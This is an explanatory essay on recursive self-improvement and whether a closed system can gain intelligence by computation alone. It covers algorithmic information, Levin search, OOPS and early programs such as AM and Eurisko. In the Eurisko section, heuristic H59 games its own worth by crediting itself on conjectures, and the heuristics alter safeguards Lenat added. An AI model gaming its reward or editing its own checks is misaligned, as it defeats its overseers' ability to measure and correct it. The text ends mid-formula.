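# Can a system make itself more intelligent without new information from outside?

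## The question, and the ideas needed to discuss it

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which a system's improvements also make it better at finding further improvements. Writers on artificial intelligence have discussed it since the early days of computing, because designing intelligent machines takes intelligence, and a machine good enough at it could work on its own successors. Much of the discussion is about how soon such a process might start and how quickly it might run. A different question is whether a system could become more intelligent by computation alone, using only the program and data it started with, or whether it would stall without new facts from observation and experiment.

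Suppose two scientists of equal ability each have a powerful computer and a copy of every book, dataset, photograph and instrument log in existence. One is locked in a room and receives no further information. The other also has a laboratory and a telescope, and can go outside. The scientist in the room has no advantage, because the other is free to ignore these extra resources. How much less the scientist in the room can learn in fifty years depends on what the two want to find out.

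### Two kinds of ignorance

Suppose that somebody in the street flips a coin after the door of the room has closed. The archive neither contains nor implies the result, so the scientist in the room can only say that the probability of heads is one half. Ten times the intelligence, or a computer the size of a planet, would not improve that answer. The other scientist can look out of the door and see how the coin landed.

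Now suppose that both want the prime factors of 147,573,952,589,676,412,927, which is 2^67 − 1. The mathematician Édouard Lucas showed in 1876 that this number has smaller factors, but his method did not reveal them. Frank Nelson Cole found them in 1903: 193,707,721 and 761,838,257,287. Finding them took a great deal of arithmetic, which a present-day computer can do within a second, but no new observations, because the factors follow from the number itself. Lucas's kind of ignorance is usually called logical uncertainty, which is uncertainty about facts that follow from what one already knows but that one has not yet computed.

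Some facts in natural science, like the factors, can be found using only the archive, so the contrast between the coin and the factors is not one between natural science and mathematics. A survey photograph in the archive may show a comet that nobody noticed, which the scientist in the room can discover. The melting point of a new alloy may follow from equations in the archive, but if the calculation would take a thousand years, the scientist with the laboratory can melt a sample in a morning. A laboratory therefore supplies facts that no calculation on the archive could yield, and it sometimes supplies other facts much sooner than a calculation would.

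With unlimited computing power, a system would need to learn only facts like the result of a coin toss from outside. *Complexity and Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, 2008) argues that looking at the real stars helps one work out where in the universe one is, but teaches little mathematics that one could not learn with closed eyes by simulating an equally large universe. This is a claim about what is possible in principle, and nobody has a computer that could run such a simulation.

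### Self-improvement as learning

The room illustrates a closed system, which receives no data from outside after it starts but may compute for as long as its hardware allows. An open system can observe the outside world, or act on it and see what happens. External information means facts that a system has to observe because no computation on its program and stored data could produce them. A closed system may start with a large store of data, even most of the internet. A system with a source of true randomness counts as open, because every random bit comes from outside.

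People use "recursive self-improvement" to mean different things. Researchers at METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, note that everyone means that models' capabilities feed back in some way into improving models. Some writers apply the term to any such feedback, while others reserve it for feedback strong enough to cause faster-than-exponential growth, or for growth without human involvement. The first sense is enough for asking what a closed system can gain, because it leaves open how fast the gains come and whether they run out.

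Even the weaker sense excludes many improvements a system can make to itself. *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* (Yampolskiy, 2015) requires that a system get "better at getting better". An optimising compiler, a program that rewrites other programs to run faster, does not meet this requirement. Applied to its own code, it might become about 20 per cent more efficient. A second pass might add 3 per cent, and after a few more passes the gains reach zero. The compiler is more efficient but no better at inventing optimisations. Buying more memory of a type the system already uses does not qualify either, whereas designing a faster type would. Yampolskiy also lists as an open problem whether recursive self-improvement could take place in an isolated system at all.

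Learning, in the broad sense that machine learning researchers use, is performance that improves with experience, and that experience need not come from outside. Suppose the scientist in the room has two factoring programs and does not know which is faster on sixty-digit numbers. The scientist runs both on a hundred such numbers, finds that one is faster on ninety of them, and uses that one from then on. This experiment improves later performance, even though the two programs and the hundred numbers already determined every result. If the scientist spends the saved time testing more methods, including methods for inventing methods, each improvement can help produce the next.

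The thesis under examination generalises this case by treating self-improvement as learning in which the experience may be the output of the system's own computations. Vanessa Kosoy's *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023) gives this idea a mathematical setting. Kosoy's "metacognitive agent" acts on and observes the world through an external interface, and it can also run any program and observe the output through an internal one. It forms beliefs about computations and about the world by the same learning process, and Kosoy describes this metacognition as "a form of self-improvement". On Kosoy's account, an agent has learned a fact when its behaviour is optimal given that fact, so a belief that it stores and never uses does not count. The 2023 text sets out a research direction, with most of its theorems still to be proved.

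An obvious objection is that a system cannot learn anything from a computation, because the program and its input already determine the output. The precise version of this objection depends on a particular measure of information.

### Kolmogorov complexity

Take two strings of a million bits. One consists of the first million binary digits of pi. The other records a million tosses of a fair coin. To the eye they look equally patternless. But a short program can print the digits of pi, and almost certainly no short program can print the tosses. In the 1960s Ray Solomonoff, Andrey Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin independently turned this difference into a definition. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string x, or its algorithmic information, is the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs x and then halts:

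K(x) = min { length of p : program p outputs x }

Grünwald and Vitányi (2008) explain in *Algorithmic Information Theory* that one fixed program can print any number of digits of pi, given only how many to print. Writing down "one million" takes about 20 bits, so the program and this number together take perhaps a couple of thousand bits in an ordinary programming language.

A string of a million coin tosses almost certainly has no program much shorter than itself, and its complexity is about a million bits. This follows from counting the possible strings and programs. There are 2^1,000,000 strings of a million bits, but fewer than 2^999,980 programs shorter than 999,980 bits, and each program prints at most one string. So fewer than one string in 2^20, about one in a million, has a program that saves more than 20 bits.

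These lengths depend on the programming language, but the difference between any two languages is bounded. Grünwald and Vitányi give the example of Java and LISP. A Java program for a string x becomes a LISP program for x when a Java translator written in LISP is placed in front of it. The LISP complexity of x therefore exceeds its Java complexity by at most the length of the translator, which is the same for every x. The same argument works in the other direction. A translator of a few thousand bits makes little difference for a million-bit string but a very large one for a thirty-bit string. *Two-Dimensional Kolmogorov Complexity and Validation of the Coding Theorem Method by Compressibility* (2012) warns that in practice the constant can be arbitrarily large. Theorems in this field hold "up to an additive constant", so the size of that constant matters when applying one of them to an actual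 machine.

No program can compute K for every string. Suppose a program ten million bits long could. A slightly longer program could then go through all strings in order, compute the complexity of each, and print the first whose complexity exceeds a billion bits. But that program would itself be a description of the string, only a little over ten million bits long, which contradicts the string's complexity being over a billion bits. A program can still find upper limits on K. Any compressed file that unpacks to x, together with the unpacking program, shows that K(x) is no larger than their combined length. This limit may be very loose. The digits of pi have a short description, but someone had to discover it. An ordinary compression program barely shortens the digits, because it looks for repetition and they contain little.

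K does not depend on running time. Two programs of the same length count the same, even if one finishes in a second and the other runs for billions of years. Oddly, this means the coin flip gives the scientist in the room more information than the factors of 2^67 − 1, which Cole found in 1903. The flip adds one bit, while the factors add almost nothing because a short program can compute them from the number. A closed system provably can gain almost no algorithmic information by any amount of computing, and the dispute over self-improvement is largely about whether that matters.

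A harder case than pi is the pseudorandom generator used in cryptography, a program that stretches a short random seed into a long string. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) uses such generators to argue that the amount of information in an object depends on the computing power of the observer. Suppose a generator turns a 256-bit seed into a million bits of output. The output has low complexity, because the seed and a short program are enough to produce it. A scientist with unlimited time could try all 2^256 seeds (about 10^77), find the one that fits, and predict every further bit. But if the generator is secure, which is a well-supported conjecture, a scientist with any realistic amount of time can do no better than guess the next bit, even though the seed and the program determine it.

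### Priors and Solomonoff induction

A prior is the set of weights that a learner gives to hypotheses before it sees any data. Learning cannot start without one, because the same data support different conclusions under different weights. Suppose a coin comes up heads ten times in a row, and the only hypotheses are a fair coin and a coin with two heads. This run is 1,024 times as likely with the two-headed coin. A learner who began by giving the two-headed coin one chance in a thousand should now give it about 51 per cent. A learner who began at one in a million should now give it about 0.1 per cent, and both have reasoned correctly. A closed system starts with its prior, and if it revises how it learns, it does so by rules it already has. As Yudkowsky puts it, a mind that changes how it learns after seeing X must already have believed that X was a reason to change.

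Solomonoff induction is an ideal predictor that uses the most general prior of this kind. It treats every possible program as a hypothesis about where the data come from and halves the weight for each extra bit of length, so a program ten bits shorter gets 1,024 times the weight. It drops programs whose output conflicts with the data so far and predicts the next bit from the weighted average of the rest. If the data are the digits of pi, the programs that print pi soon hold most of the weight. If the shortest of them is 2,000 bits long, the predictor's losses over the whole endless sequence total at most 2,000 bits, on a scale where a fifty-fifty guess loses one bit. The predictor never improves on coin tosses in this way, and keeps losing about one bit per toss forever.

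The predictor is uncomputable because no procedure can determine in general which programs will ever produce the next bit. Kosoy notes that capping the programs' resources typically makes the scheme computable, but still far too computationally demanding to run. The ideal, uncapped predictor has in effect already done all possible computation, so only more data could improve it. Only a learner that falls short of this ideal, as every real one does, can improve by computing more without new data.

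### Three meanings of "more intelligent"

People who disagree about whether a closed system can make itself more intelligent often have different achievements in mind. The most modest is doing the same tasks faster, as when the scientist in the room rewrites a factoring program and gets the same factors in half the time. Yampolskiy also includes using less memory, and he separates constant speed-ups from the far more valuable changes of method that alter how the time or memory needed grows as problems get larger.

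A system can also become better at what it does in a fixed time. For example, a chess program might play stronger moves with three minutes to think, or a forecaster might make more accurate estimates by the same deadline. Speed often brings this kind of improvement, because a faster program can examine more possibilities in the time available, but not always. In Yampolskiy's example, researchers have completely solved checkers, and no amount of extra intelligence will improve on perfect play.

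The most ambitious meaning is the ability to do something that was impossible before at any speed, such as calling the coin in the street. A closed system is poorly placed to gain such an ability. If it can run any program, it can run any successor it is able to write, so it could eventually have worked out whatever the successor could. This reasoning assumes unlimited time and memory. On a real machine, the original program may need more memory for a task than the room contains, and a program that uses less memory can then do a task that the original could never have finished.

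The reasoning also does not apply to the two more modest meanings, which matter a great deal to a scientist with fifty years to work. A method that cuts a calculation from ten thousand years to a week does not change what the room could have produced in principle, but it gives the scientist an answer they would otherwise not have lived to see.

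## From the child machine to the "bootstrap fallacy", 1948 to 2007

A machine that designs its own successors must be able to build something more complicated than itself, and it is not obvious that any machine can. The mathematician John von Neumann worked on this problem in lectures in 1948 and 1949 and in an unfinished manuscript. Arthur Burks completed and edited the material after von Neumann's death as *Theory of Self-Reproducing Automata* (von Neumann, 1966).

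### Von Neumann's complexity barrier

Von Neumann started from two observations that seem to contradict each other. The first is that a machine tool is more complicated than the parts it makes. In general, a machine that builds another machine must contain a complete description of it and rules for assembling it, so one would expect each generation of machines to be simpler than the last. The second is that living organisms descend from much simpler ones, which cannot have contained a description of their descendants.

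Von Neumann used "complication" to mean how difficult and involved an object's capabilities are, not how intricate the object is. He had no way to measure this, so he counted parts instead, which he admitted was crude. (A machine that only lays bricks can build a wall with more parts than itself.) He concluded that machines below a critical size can build only simpler machines, while above it the process can become "explosive", with each machine building others more capable than itself. He guessed that the critical size is in the millions of parts if machines consist of one or two dozen kinds of simple part. According to the AI researcher John Storrs Hall in *Self-improving AI* (2007), von Neumann called this the "complexity barrier" and came to study self-reproduction because he was looking for machines that could cross it.

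To show that decline is not inevitable, von Neumann designed on paper a machine that copies itself. It floats among an unlimited supply of loose parts and has three components:

- A constructor, A, reads the description of any machine and assembles that machine, using up the description as it goes.
- A copier, B, turns one description into two.
- A controller, C, has B copy the description, has A build the machine from one of the copies, and then attaches the other copy to the new machine and sets it free.

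If the machine is given a description of A + B + C, it builds another A + B + C with its own copy of the description. The design works because it uses the description twice, once as instructions to follow and once as text to copy without interpreting. The machine therefore doesn't need to understand itself to reproduce. Understanding may matter more for deliberate redesign. Yampolskiy, in *On the Limits of Recursively Self-Improving AGI* (2015), suggests that a system complex enough to improve itself might be too complex to understand itself, just as a squirrel cannot understand how its own brain works.

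The description can also include a further machine, D, which does some other job. If a random accident changes the part of the description that specifies D, the offspring contains an altered machine, D', and passes it on to its own offspring. An accident in the part that specifies A, B or C usually leaves the offspring sterile. According to *From Idea to Reality*, a history of self-reproducing machines, von Neumann wanted machines that could do useful tasks as well as reproduce, and whose tasks could grow more complex as the machines evolved.

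This design showed that a machine can produce another as complicated as itself, and that altered versions can reproduce too, but it left open whether successive alterations would lead to progress. Von Neumann listed evolution towards more complicated and more efficient machines as a separate question, which he said nobody could answer properly without a clearer definition of "efficiency". His mutations are accidents, and no component of the machine selects the good ones. In nature the environment selects them, and von Neumann insisted that it is meaningless to call an automaton good or bad without specifying its surroundings. An evolving population of this kind is an open system, because both the random changes and the test of survival come from outside.

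### Turing's child machine and Good's ultraintelligent machine

In his 1950 paper on machine intelligence, Alan Turing said he could write about a thousand digits of program a day. At that rate, he estimated, sixty people might write a program equal to an adult mind in fifty years, if they never had to throw any work away. Because this would take so long, he proposed writing a program like a child's mind, with "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets", and then educating it. Hall estimates that educating it would take under 1 per cent of the effort of writing the adult program directly, since bringing up a person takes part of one adult's time for about twenty years.

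The child machine is an open system because most of what the adult machine knows would come from its teacher. Its success would therefore not show that a machine can improve by computation alone. But the proposal treats the ability to learn as the essential thing to build and leaves knowledge for later. According to Mühlenbein in *Artificial Intelligence and Neural Networks*, von Neumann doubted that learning from a teacher would be enough to create artificial intelligence.

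In 1955 John McCarthy, Marvin Minsky, Nathaniel Rochester and Claude Shannon proposed the Dartmouth summer workshop that gave artificial intelligence its name. Self-improvement was the fifth of the seven topics in their proposal. In three sentences, they wrote that a truly intelligent machine would probably improve itself, that some schemes for this already existed, and that it might be possible to study the question abstractly. They did not describe any of the schemes.

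In 1965, the statistician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine, in a passage that Yampolskiy quotes, as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Good argued that because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can. He concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would follow and leave human intelligence far behind.

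The first step of this argument is fairly strong. If the machine was the best that people could build, a better designer should be able to improve on it, provided that a better design exists. But an explosion needs more than one step. If the second machine is 10 per cent better than the first, the third is 5 per cent better than the second, and each later percentage gain is half the one before, even an endless series of successors ends up only about 21 per cent better than the first machine. In a later version of the argument, which Yampolskiy summarises, the philosopher David Chalmers made explicit the missing assumption that increases in intelligence must bring proportionate increases in the ability to design the next generation. Good also starts from a machine that is already far above human level, and he does not specify whether it would have a laboratory.

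### AM: a program that explored mathematics

Two programs by Douglas Lenat, AM and Eurisko, were early practical tests of these ideas. Lenat described the first in his Stanford thesis, *AM* (Lenat, 1976). AM started with 115 simple concepts from set theory, such as equality and deletion, and about 250 heuristics, or rules of thumb. It stored each concept as a form with about 25 headings, including "definition", "examples", "generalisations" and "worth". Most headings started blank, and all AM did was fill them in.

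AM kept a list of tasks, each with reasons in its favour, and repeatedly carried out the one with the best reasons. Some heuristics proposed tasks, some carried them out, and others rated how interesting the results were. AM discarded dull new concepts and gave very interesting ones their own records, with new blank fields to fill in.

One heuristic was to try a looser version of a test if ten times as many objects failed it as passed. When AM looked for pairs of equal sets, it found hardly any, so it loosened equality to "has the same length as", which is a first step towards the idea of number. Another heuristic, for any operation whose results can be put in order, was to look at the objects that give extreme results. Applied to finding a number's divisors, it picks out the numbers with the fewest divisors, which are the primes.

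In this way AM reached the natural numbers, multiplication, factors and primes. It also conjectured that every whole number greater than one is a product of primes in only one way. It proved nothing, because Lenat had not designed it to, and he reports that it discovered no mathematics by itself that was new to humanity. But apart from what its user typed in, AM's only evidence was examples it had computed, so it is a small but real case of a program learning from its own results.

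AM then slowed down and stopped finding much of interest. Lenat's first explanation was that AM could invent new concepts but not new heuristics. Lenat and Brown's *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work* repeats this in its abstract. AM's rules suited set theory, and when it moved into number theory it had no powerful rules specific to numbers.

In *EURISKO* (Lenat, 1983), Lenat writes that AM did well at first because many useful ideas in elementary mathematics are very short in Lisp, the programming language he had used to write it, which has close ties to mathematical logic. Each concept's definition was a short piece of Lisp code, and AM made new concepts by altering that code, so in Lenat's view it was really exploring small Lisp programs. For example, the definition of "a set of sets" tests whether something is a set and whether each of its members is also a set. Replacing "set" with "list"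 throughout gives the definition of "a list of lists", which also makes sense. As AM built on its own results, its definitions grew from a couple of lines to half a page, and changes to code of that length seldom produced anything useful.

Lisp thus acted partly as a prior for AM. A program that tries small changes to short expressions will mostly find ideas that its language can express briefly, and in Lisp, by design, many of those ideas are mathematical. Lisp's human designers gave AM this advantage, which ran out as the definitions grew longer.

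Haase, who partly rebuilt both of Lenat's programs at MIT, found a more specific fault in *Discovery Systems* (1987). A program that can only combine the concepts it was given soon runs out of combinations. With 115 concepts, a rule that joins two of them has 13,225 ordered pairs to try. To go further, the program has to be able to use its new concepts as raw material. AM reached numbers through a heuristic named CANONIZE, which replaced every element of a list with the same symbol, so that any two lists of equal length became identical. A row of five identical symbols can stand for the number five. But CANONIZE worked by recognising a few simple changes to the structure of lists, and these rows had no structure left for it to work on, so AM never used it again. Haase adds that Lenat himself named the result "Numbers", and so supplied the connection between the rows of symbols and the idea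 of number.

Other researchers found it hard to tell what had produced the results. Ritchie and Hanna (1984), in *AM*, used the program as an example of impressive AI work whose techniques remain obscure. Lenat (1982) had drafted a reply to such criticism. He agreed that the details his critics called obscure were central to how AM worked, because much of its power came from writing and testing tiny Lisp programs. The computer scientist Tom Dietterich called AM a success for its behaviour but a "methodological failure", because nobody had done the follow-up studies needed to explain its successes and failures.

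### Eurisko: heuristics that changed heuristics

Since AM seemed to lack new heuristics, Lenat designed his next program, Eurisko, to explore heuristics as one more subject. It stored each heuristic in the same format as any other concept, with a worth between 0 and 1,000, so one heuristic could examine and rewrite another. The first results were terrible, because many heuristics contained more than a page of Lisp and random changes to that much code nearly always broke it. Over six years Lenat, with some help from the program, divided the heuristics into many small labelled pieces. The average piece shrank from 60 lines to 3, and changes began to produce useful rules again.

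Lenat describes one such change in detail. A heuristic labelled H12 had often succeeded, and Eurisko had another heuristic for generalising any rule with a good record. It applied this to H12 by replacing "and" with "or" in the test that decided when H12 might be relevant. The new test passed more often, but H12 was never relevant in the additional cases. Eurisko deleted the new version and wrote several heuristics, each of which would have prevented the mistake. It tried them out cautiously, recorded how they did, and permanently kept one against replacing "and" with "or" in such tests. Eurisko had learned something about how to improve itself from the results of its own computations.

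Other changes went wrong unexpectedly. One early heuristic, H59, quickly reached a worth of 999. Lenat found that it added its own name to the list of discoverers whenever Eurisko made a highly rated conjecture. The heuristics could alter any safeguard he added, so he eventually had to create a small part of the program that they could not modify. Eurisko could also rewrite the code controlling its overall operation, which Lenat reports always caused bugs. Eurisko learned by trying changes and seeing what happened, whereas the later Gödel machine is designed to change itself only after proving that the change will help.

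Eurisko's best-known success was in Traveller, a science-fiction wargame in which each player spends a trillion credits designing a fleet. Lenat entered 146 concepts describing the rules, along with a conventional starting fleet of about twenty large ships. Eurisko altered the fleet, simulated battles that took between 2 and 30 minutes each, and turned the differences between winners and losers into design rules. After some 1,300 hours of computing, it had a fleet of 96 ships, most of them slow and heavily armoured, with many small weapons. In a typical tournament battle, Eurisko lost about 15 ships in the first exchange of fire and its opponent lost only 5, but that left Eurisko with 81 ships and its opponent with 15. Eurisko won the national tournament in 1981. The organisers changed the rules, and it won again in 1982 with fast ships that had no armour.

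The second win is better evidence of self-improvement than the first. In 1981 Eurisko formed a general rule that the best design is usually nearly, but not quite, extreme. In 1982 it used this rule to design a key ship quickly, so an earlier discovery made a later one easier. Lenat saw the same thing in a simulation of biological evolution, which made almost no progress with random mutations but improved rapidly once heuristics guided them.

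It is less clear how much of the Traveller victory was Eurisko's own work. Every morning Lenat went through the night's results, removed heuristics he thought were wrong and rewarded those he liked. His impression was that he deserved about 60 per cent of the credit and the program 40 per cent, and he wrote that neither could have won alone. Eurisko produced all the novel designs, but Lenat's daily filtering gave it outside information, so it was not a closed system in practice. It found no powerful new heuristics for set theory or number theory, which experts had already explored thoroughly.

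The winning designs also show what a program can learn from a fixed set of rules. In Traveller, a hit on the crew reduced its number to the next lower power of ten. Eurisko designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them 101, so the first hit left 100 and made no difference. The rules already implied this trick, but the game's designers had not noticed it. They had run their own computer model, whose results favoured about twenty huge ships. Eurisko had learned something true about the game but, as Lenat acknowledged, probably little about real navies. He drew the same lesson for physics, arguing that a program that experiments on a simulator built on Newton's laws might rediscover those laws but would not arrive at Einstein's.

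### Hall on the "bootstrap fallacy"

By 2007, when Hall wrote his review, some researchers called the belief that a machine could improve itself without limit the "bootstrap fallacy", because programs built to do this kept stalling at a disappointingly low level. Hall asked whether this limit applies to all possible learning machines or only to those that people had built. He used "universality" for the level of ability, if there is one, at which a program can improve itself without limit. A mind that can build its equal may still fall short of that level, since its equal may be just as limited.

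Hall also distinguished universality from speed. A program as intelligent as a person but a thousand times as fast could take a college course in ten minutes and still have a limit on what it can learn.

The first of his three arguments against universality is that no known individual, animal or human, improves without limit. Chimpanzees learn a great deal but could never build an artificial chimpanzee mind, and people pass through fixed stages of learning and settle into a stable understanding of the world. These examples show that intelligence can have a limit, but not that it must have one.

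The argument from experience rests on attempts made up to 2007. In Hall's summary, programs that learned from experience could not learn outside an area chosen in advance, and programs with general abilities "learned" only when somebody reprogrammed them. AM and Eurisko came closest to the learning researchers wanted, but they also stalled. These attempts are good evidence about programs of that type and size, all of them tiny by present standards. Lenat and Haase also blamed particular faults, such as unwieldy code and concepts that the program could not reuse, which a better design might avoid.

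The argument from inductive bias is more theoretical. A learner needs some bias towards certain hypotheses, and a stronger bias makes it learn faster but over a narrower range. A learner fast enough to be useful will therefore be too narrow to be universal. Hall replies that a community of many learners with different biases can search among its members for one that suits the problem. This weakens the objection but does not remove it, because the community's way of searching is also a bias, though a broader one.

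On the other side, Hall points to Solomonoff induction, an ideal predictor that finds any regularity in its data. No program can carry it out in full, but Hall sees no barrier to better and better approximations, and so no fixed level at which learning must stop. He calls this result only suggestive. It concerns how much a learner can extract from the data it receives, so a better approximation would get more out of the archive in the locked room but would not reveal the result of a coin toss in the street.

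Hall's argument from evolution starts from AM's failure. Like AM, evolution searches for new structures and builds on what it finds, and the number of possibilities keeps growing. If that growth were enough to stop a search, he argues, life should have stalled at single cells. He concludes that some technique must keep the search manageable, and that programmers might be able to copy it. But evolution tests each of its products in the real world, so its success does not show that the technique would work in a closed system.

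Hall relies most on the example of the scientific community. A single scientist has a limited memory, grows set in their ways and dies. Science outlives its members and replaces its basic theories from time to time, and Hall sees no upper bound on what it can learn. If engineers can build one machine with human-level intelligence, they can build a community of such machines, which would have no upper bound either. He concludes that universality is possible and that science is an example of it.

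A few centuries without an evident ceiling count against the view that intelligence of roughly our kind must soon get stuck, though they do not prove that there is no ceiling. The argument is weaker for a closed system, because scientists do experiments. Hall cites Alfred Wegener, who proposed in 1912 that the continents drift, as an individual who overturned the orthodoxy of a field. Wegener worked largely from material that others had already collected, such as the shapes of coastlines and the distribution of fossils, and the scientist in the locked room could have done the same. But most geologists accepted the idea only in the 1960s, after ships had surveyed the magnetism of the sea floor.

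Hall's argument applies better to mathematics, where a community can check a proof without new observations. One of his examples of how far science has gone beyond our inborn ideas is the theory of the universal computer, which Turing and others worked out by reasoning. In the natural sciences, a community of machines limited to the archive could keep proposing theories as good as Wegener's, but it couldn't choose between two of them if the choice depended on a survey that nobody had yet made.

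## Programs that improve by search and proof alone, 1973 to 2018

AM and Eurisko ran on rules of thumb, and even their author could not say exactly why they had worked or why they stopped working. Another line of research began with methods simple enough to prove theorems about. These methods search possible programs in a fixed order and keep whatever passes a check or has a proof. Most need no outside data once started, so they show fairly precisely what computation alone can gain and how long it takes.

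### Levin's universal search

In 1973 Leonid Levin, a student of Kolmogorov's in Moscow, published a method for solving any problem whose solutions are easy to check. He later recalled that he had been excited by Kolmogorov's definition of informational complexity and noticed that a similar construction gives an optimal search algorithm.

The method needs a verifier, a procedure that checks whether a proposed answer is right. For the factors of 2^67 − 1, the verifier multiplies two numbers and compares the result. Levin's search runs every possible program in parallel, hands each output to the verifier, and stops at the first output that passes. It divides the time very unequally. A program of length l bits gets a share of 2^-l, so a 10-bit program gets one step in 1,024 and a 20-bit program about one step in a million. (The programs must use a code in which no complete program is the beginning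 of another. This keeps the shares from adding up to more than one.)

Suppose that some program of length l produces a correct answer in t steps, including the time for checking it. It gets one step in every 2^l, so it must finish by the time the whole search has run for 2^l × t steps. Another program may succeed earlier, but the search cannot take longer than this:

search time ≤ 2^l × t

The bound holds for every program that solves the problem, including programs that nobody has thought of. A real computer cannot run infinitely many programs in parallel, so it works in rounds. In each round it gives every program its share of a set amount of time, and it doubles that amount for the next round if no program succeeds. Working in rounds makes the search at most four times as long.

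A general solver can keep pace with the best specialised one only up to a factor of 2^l, where l is the length in bits of the winning program. That factor is the catch in a result that, as *AI Agents as Universal Task Solvers* (2025) remarks, sounds too good to be true. Computer scientists call it a constant because it does not depend on the size of the problem, but for a 100-bit program it is about 10^30. The AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber, in *Optimal Ordered Problem Solver*, quotes Levin: "Only math nerds would consider 2^500 finite."

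Taking the logarithm of the bound gives l + log₂ t, and this is the basis of Levin complexity:

Kt(x) = min { l(p) + log₂ t(p) : program p outputs x in t(p) steps }

Levin's search finds an answer x in about 2^Kt(x) steps, plus the time spent checking. Kolmogorov complexity ignores running time, but Kt counts it, and doubling the running time raises Kt as much as adding one bit to the program. Kt is computable because a program that simply prints x gives an upper limit, and we can stop running any program once its length and running time together exceed that limit.

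The smaller factor of 2^67 − 1 is a 28-bit number. A program that just prints it needs little more than 28 bits, and the search would probably reach that program before any that does clever arithmetic. So for small problems Levin's search amounts to guessing. For large enough numbers, the search reaches a good general method first, because the method's length stays the same while the factors get longer.

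### What a shorter code is worth

Suppose the solution to a problem is a program 20 bits long that runs for 1,000 steps. Levin's search needs up to 2^20 × 1,000 steps to find it, or roughly a billion. Now suppose the searcher has already solved related problems and has given short codes to the pieces of program that kept turning up in the solutions. In the new code the same program takes 8 bits, so the search needs at most 2^8 × 1,000 steps, or 256,000. That is 4,096 times fewer, and Kt has fallen from about 30 to about 18.

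If the earlier problems and the verifier were in the room from the start, this gain needed no outside data. The searcher worked out the new code from its own results, and with enough time it could have found the solution under the old code too. But the scientist in the room is short of time. A computer doing a billion steps a second would need up to 36 years to find a 50-bit program. The same 12-bit saving cuts this to about three days.

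The shares of time cannot add up to more than one, so when the new code gives one program a larger share, others get less. If the next problem is unlike the earlier ones, the search may be slower than it was with the old code. The searcher can limit this loss by dividing its time equally between the two codes, so that the search never takes more than twice as long as it would have with the old code alone.

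Levin's own method keeps no record of what worked, so its thousandth problem takes as much computation as it would have if it had come first. Some programs take less computation to find than others only because of the programming language, which somebody chose at the start.

### The Optimal Ordered Problem Solver

Schmidhuber's Optimal Ordered Problem Solver, or OOPS, first circulated in 2002, adds the missing memory. It works through a list of problems in order and freezes each successful program, so that later programs can read, call or copy it but not change it. For each new problem, OOPS spends half its time on programs that continue the most recent successful one and half on fresh programs, which can also use anything frozen. The first part of a program can change the probabilities of the instructions that could come next, and so redirect the search for the rest of that program. Schmidhuber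 shows that this sharing and bookkeeping slows the search by only a small constant factor, such as 8, compared with an ideal division of time under the same starting assumptions.

Schmidhuber tested OOPS on the Towers of Hanoi. The player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, using a third peg, one disk at a time and never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks the shortest solution has 2^n − 1 moves, so 30 disks need more than a billion. Searching through sequences of moves soon becomes hopeless, and Schmidhuber reports that the planning programs of the time tended to fail above 15 disks. But a very short program can generate the solution for any number of disks by calling itself on a smaller stack.

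OOPS had 71 basic instructions, and in a week on a personal computer it got no further than three disks in the Towers of Hanoi puzzle. Schmidhuber then started it on an easier task, writing n ones followed by n twos for every n up to 30, and added two instructions for writing the digits. For the first five cases, OOPS found longer and longer patchwork programs. At the sixth, it found a short program that called itself and worked for every n. This took about a third of a day. OOPS then returned to the disk puzzle and took two or three more days to find a ten-instruction program that solved it for three disks. The same program solved every case up to 30 disks.

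The Hanoi program benefited from the earlier program without calling it. Its first three instructions raised the probability of the instructions in the earlier program, several of which are useful in any program that calls itself. Schmidhuber calculates that all ten instructions had a probability of 9.3 × 10^-11, while the essential seven would have had a probability of 4.5 × 10^-14 without this help. A probability of 1 in 1,024 corresponds to a code of ten bits, so the earlier success had shortened the code for the solution from about 44 bits to about 33. He estimates that this cut the search time by a factor of about 1,000, from several years to a few days.

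This is one success on a pair of tasks that Schmidhuber picked to show the effect. Even there, the patchwork programs for the first five cases did not speed up the discovery of the general program at the sixth.

Schmidhuber is also unusually open about what he built into OOPS. He gave it an instruction for moving a disk, a number for each peg, and the number of disks in each puzzle, and he raised the starting probabilities of instructions he expected to be useful. He writes that, with hindsight, one could remove all but the seven instructions the solution needs, and OOPS could then solve the ten-disk puzzle in under an hour without first solving easier problems. To some extent, then, a well-chosen language can substitute for a few days of search.

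The most valuable thing Schmidhuber supplied was the order of the problems. OOPS doesn't invent easier problems for itself, and he says its speed-up comes from "external information encoded within an ordered task sequence". A system that holds the whole list from the start is still closed in the sense used here. But Schmidhuber chose the list knowing that both tasks involve programs that call themselves, and a bad choice could have made the search slower than having no list. The 12 bits saved in the example of the 20-bit program also depend on the earlier problems being relevant. To get the same benefit unaided, a closed system would have to invent useful problems for itself.

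Learning of this kind is nearly necessary, because faster hardware barely offsets the factor 2^l. Schmidhuber imagines a computer with the mass of the sun, running at the physical limit of about 10^51 operations per second for each kilogram. In one minute it might find a new 200-bit program that runs for 10^20 steps, but it would not find a 300-bit program of the same kind for centuries. A searcher can reach long programs only by making a series of short additions to what it already has.

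### Hutter's fastest algorithm for everything

Levin's search doesn't help when checking an answer is nearly as hard as finding it. For example, the known ways of checking the product of two large matrices (tables of numbers) with certainty take about as long as a fast method of multiplying them. Hutter (2002), in *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems*, avoided this problem by checking the program instead of its answers. His algorithm starts with a formal specification of the problem, such as a slow program that solves it, and looks for proofs that some other program gives the same results within a stated time.

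It divides the computer's time between three processes:

- One process, with 10 per cent of the time, writes out every possible proof in order of length. Whenever a proof shows that a program is correct and has a certain time limit, the process adds the program to a list.
- Another, also with 10 per cent, calculates what those time limits are for the input in hand.
- The last, with 80 per cent, runs whichever listed program currently has the lowest limit. It runs the program for 1 step, then afresh for 2, then 4, then 8, and so on, switching to a better program when one appears.

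Hutter proves that the total time to solve the problem for an input x satisfies

time ≤ 5 × t(x) + d × b(x) + c

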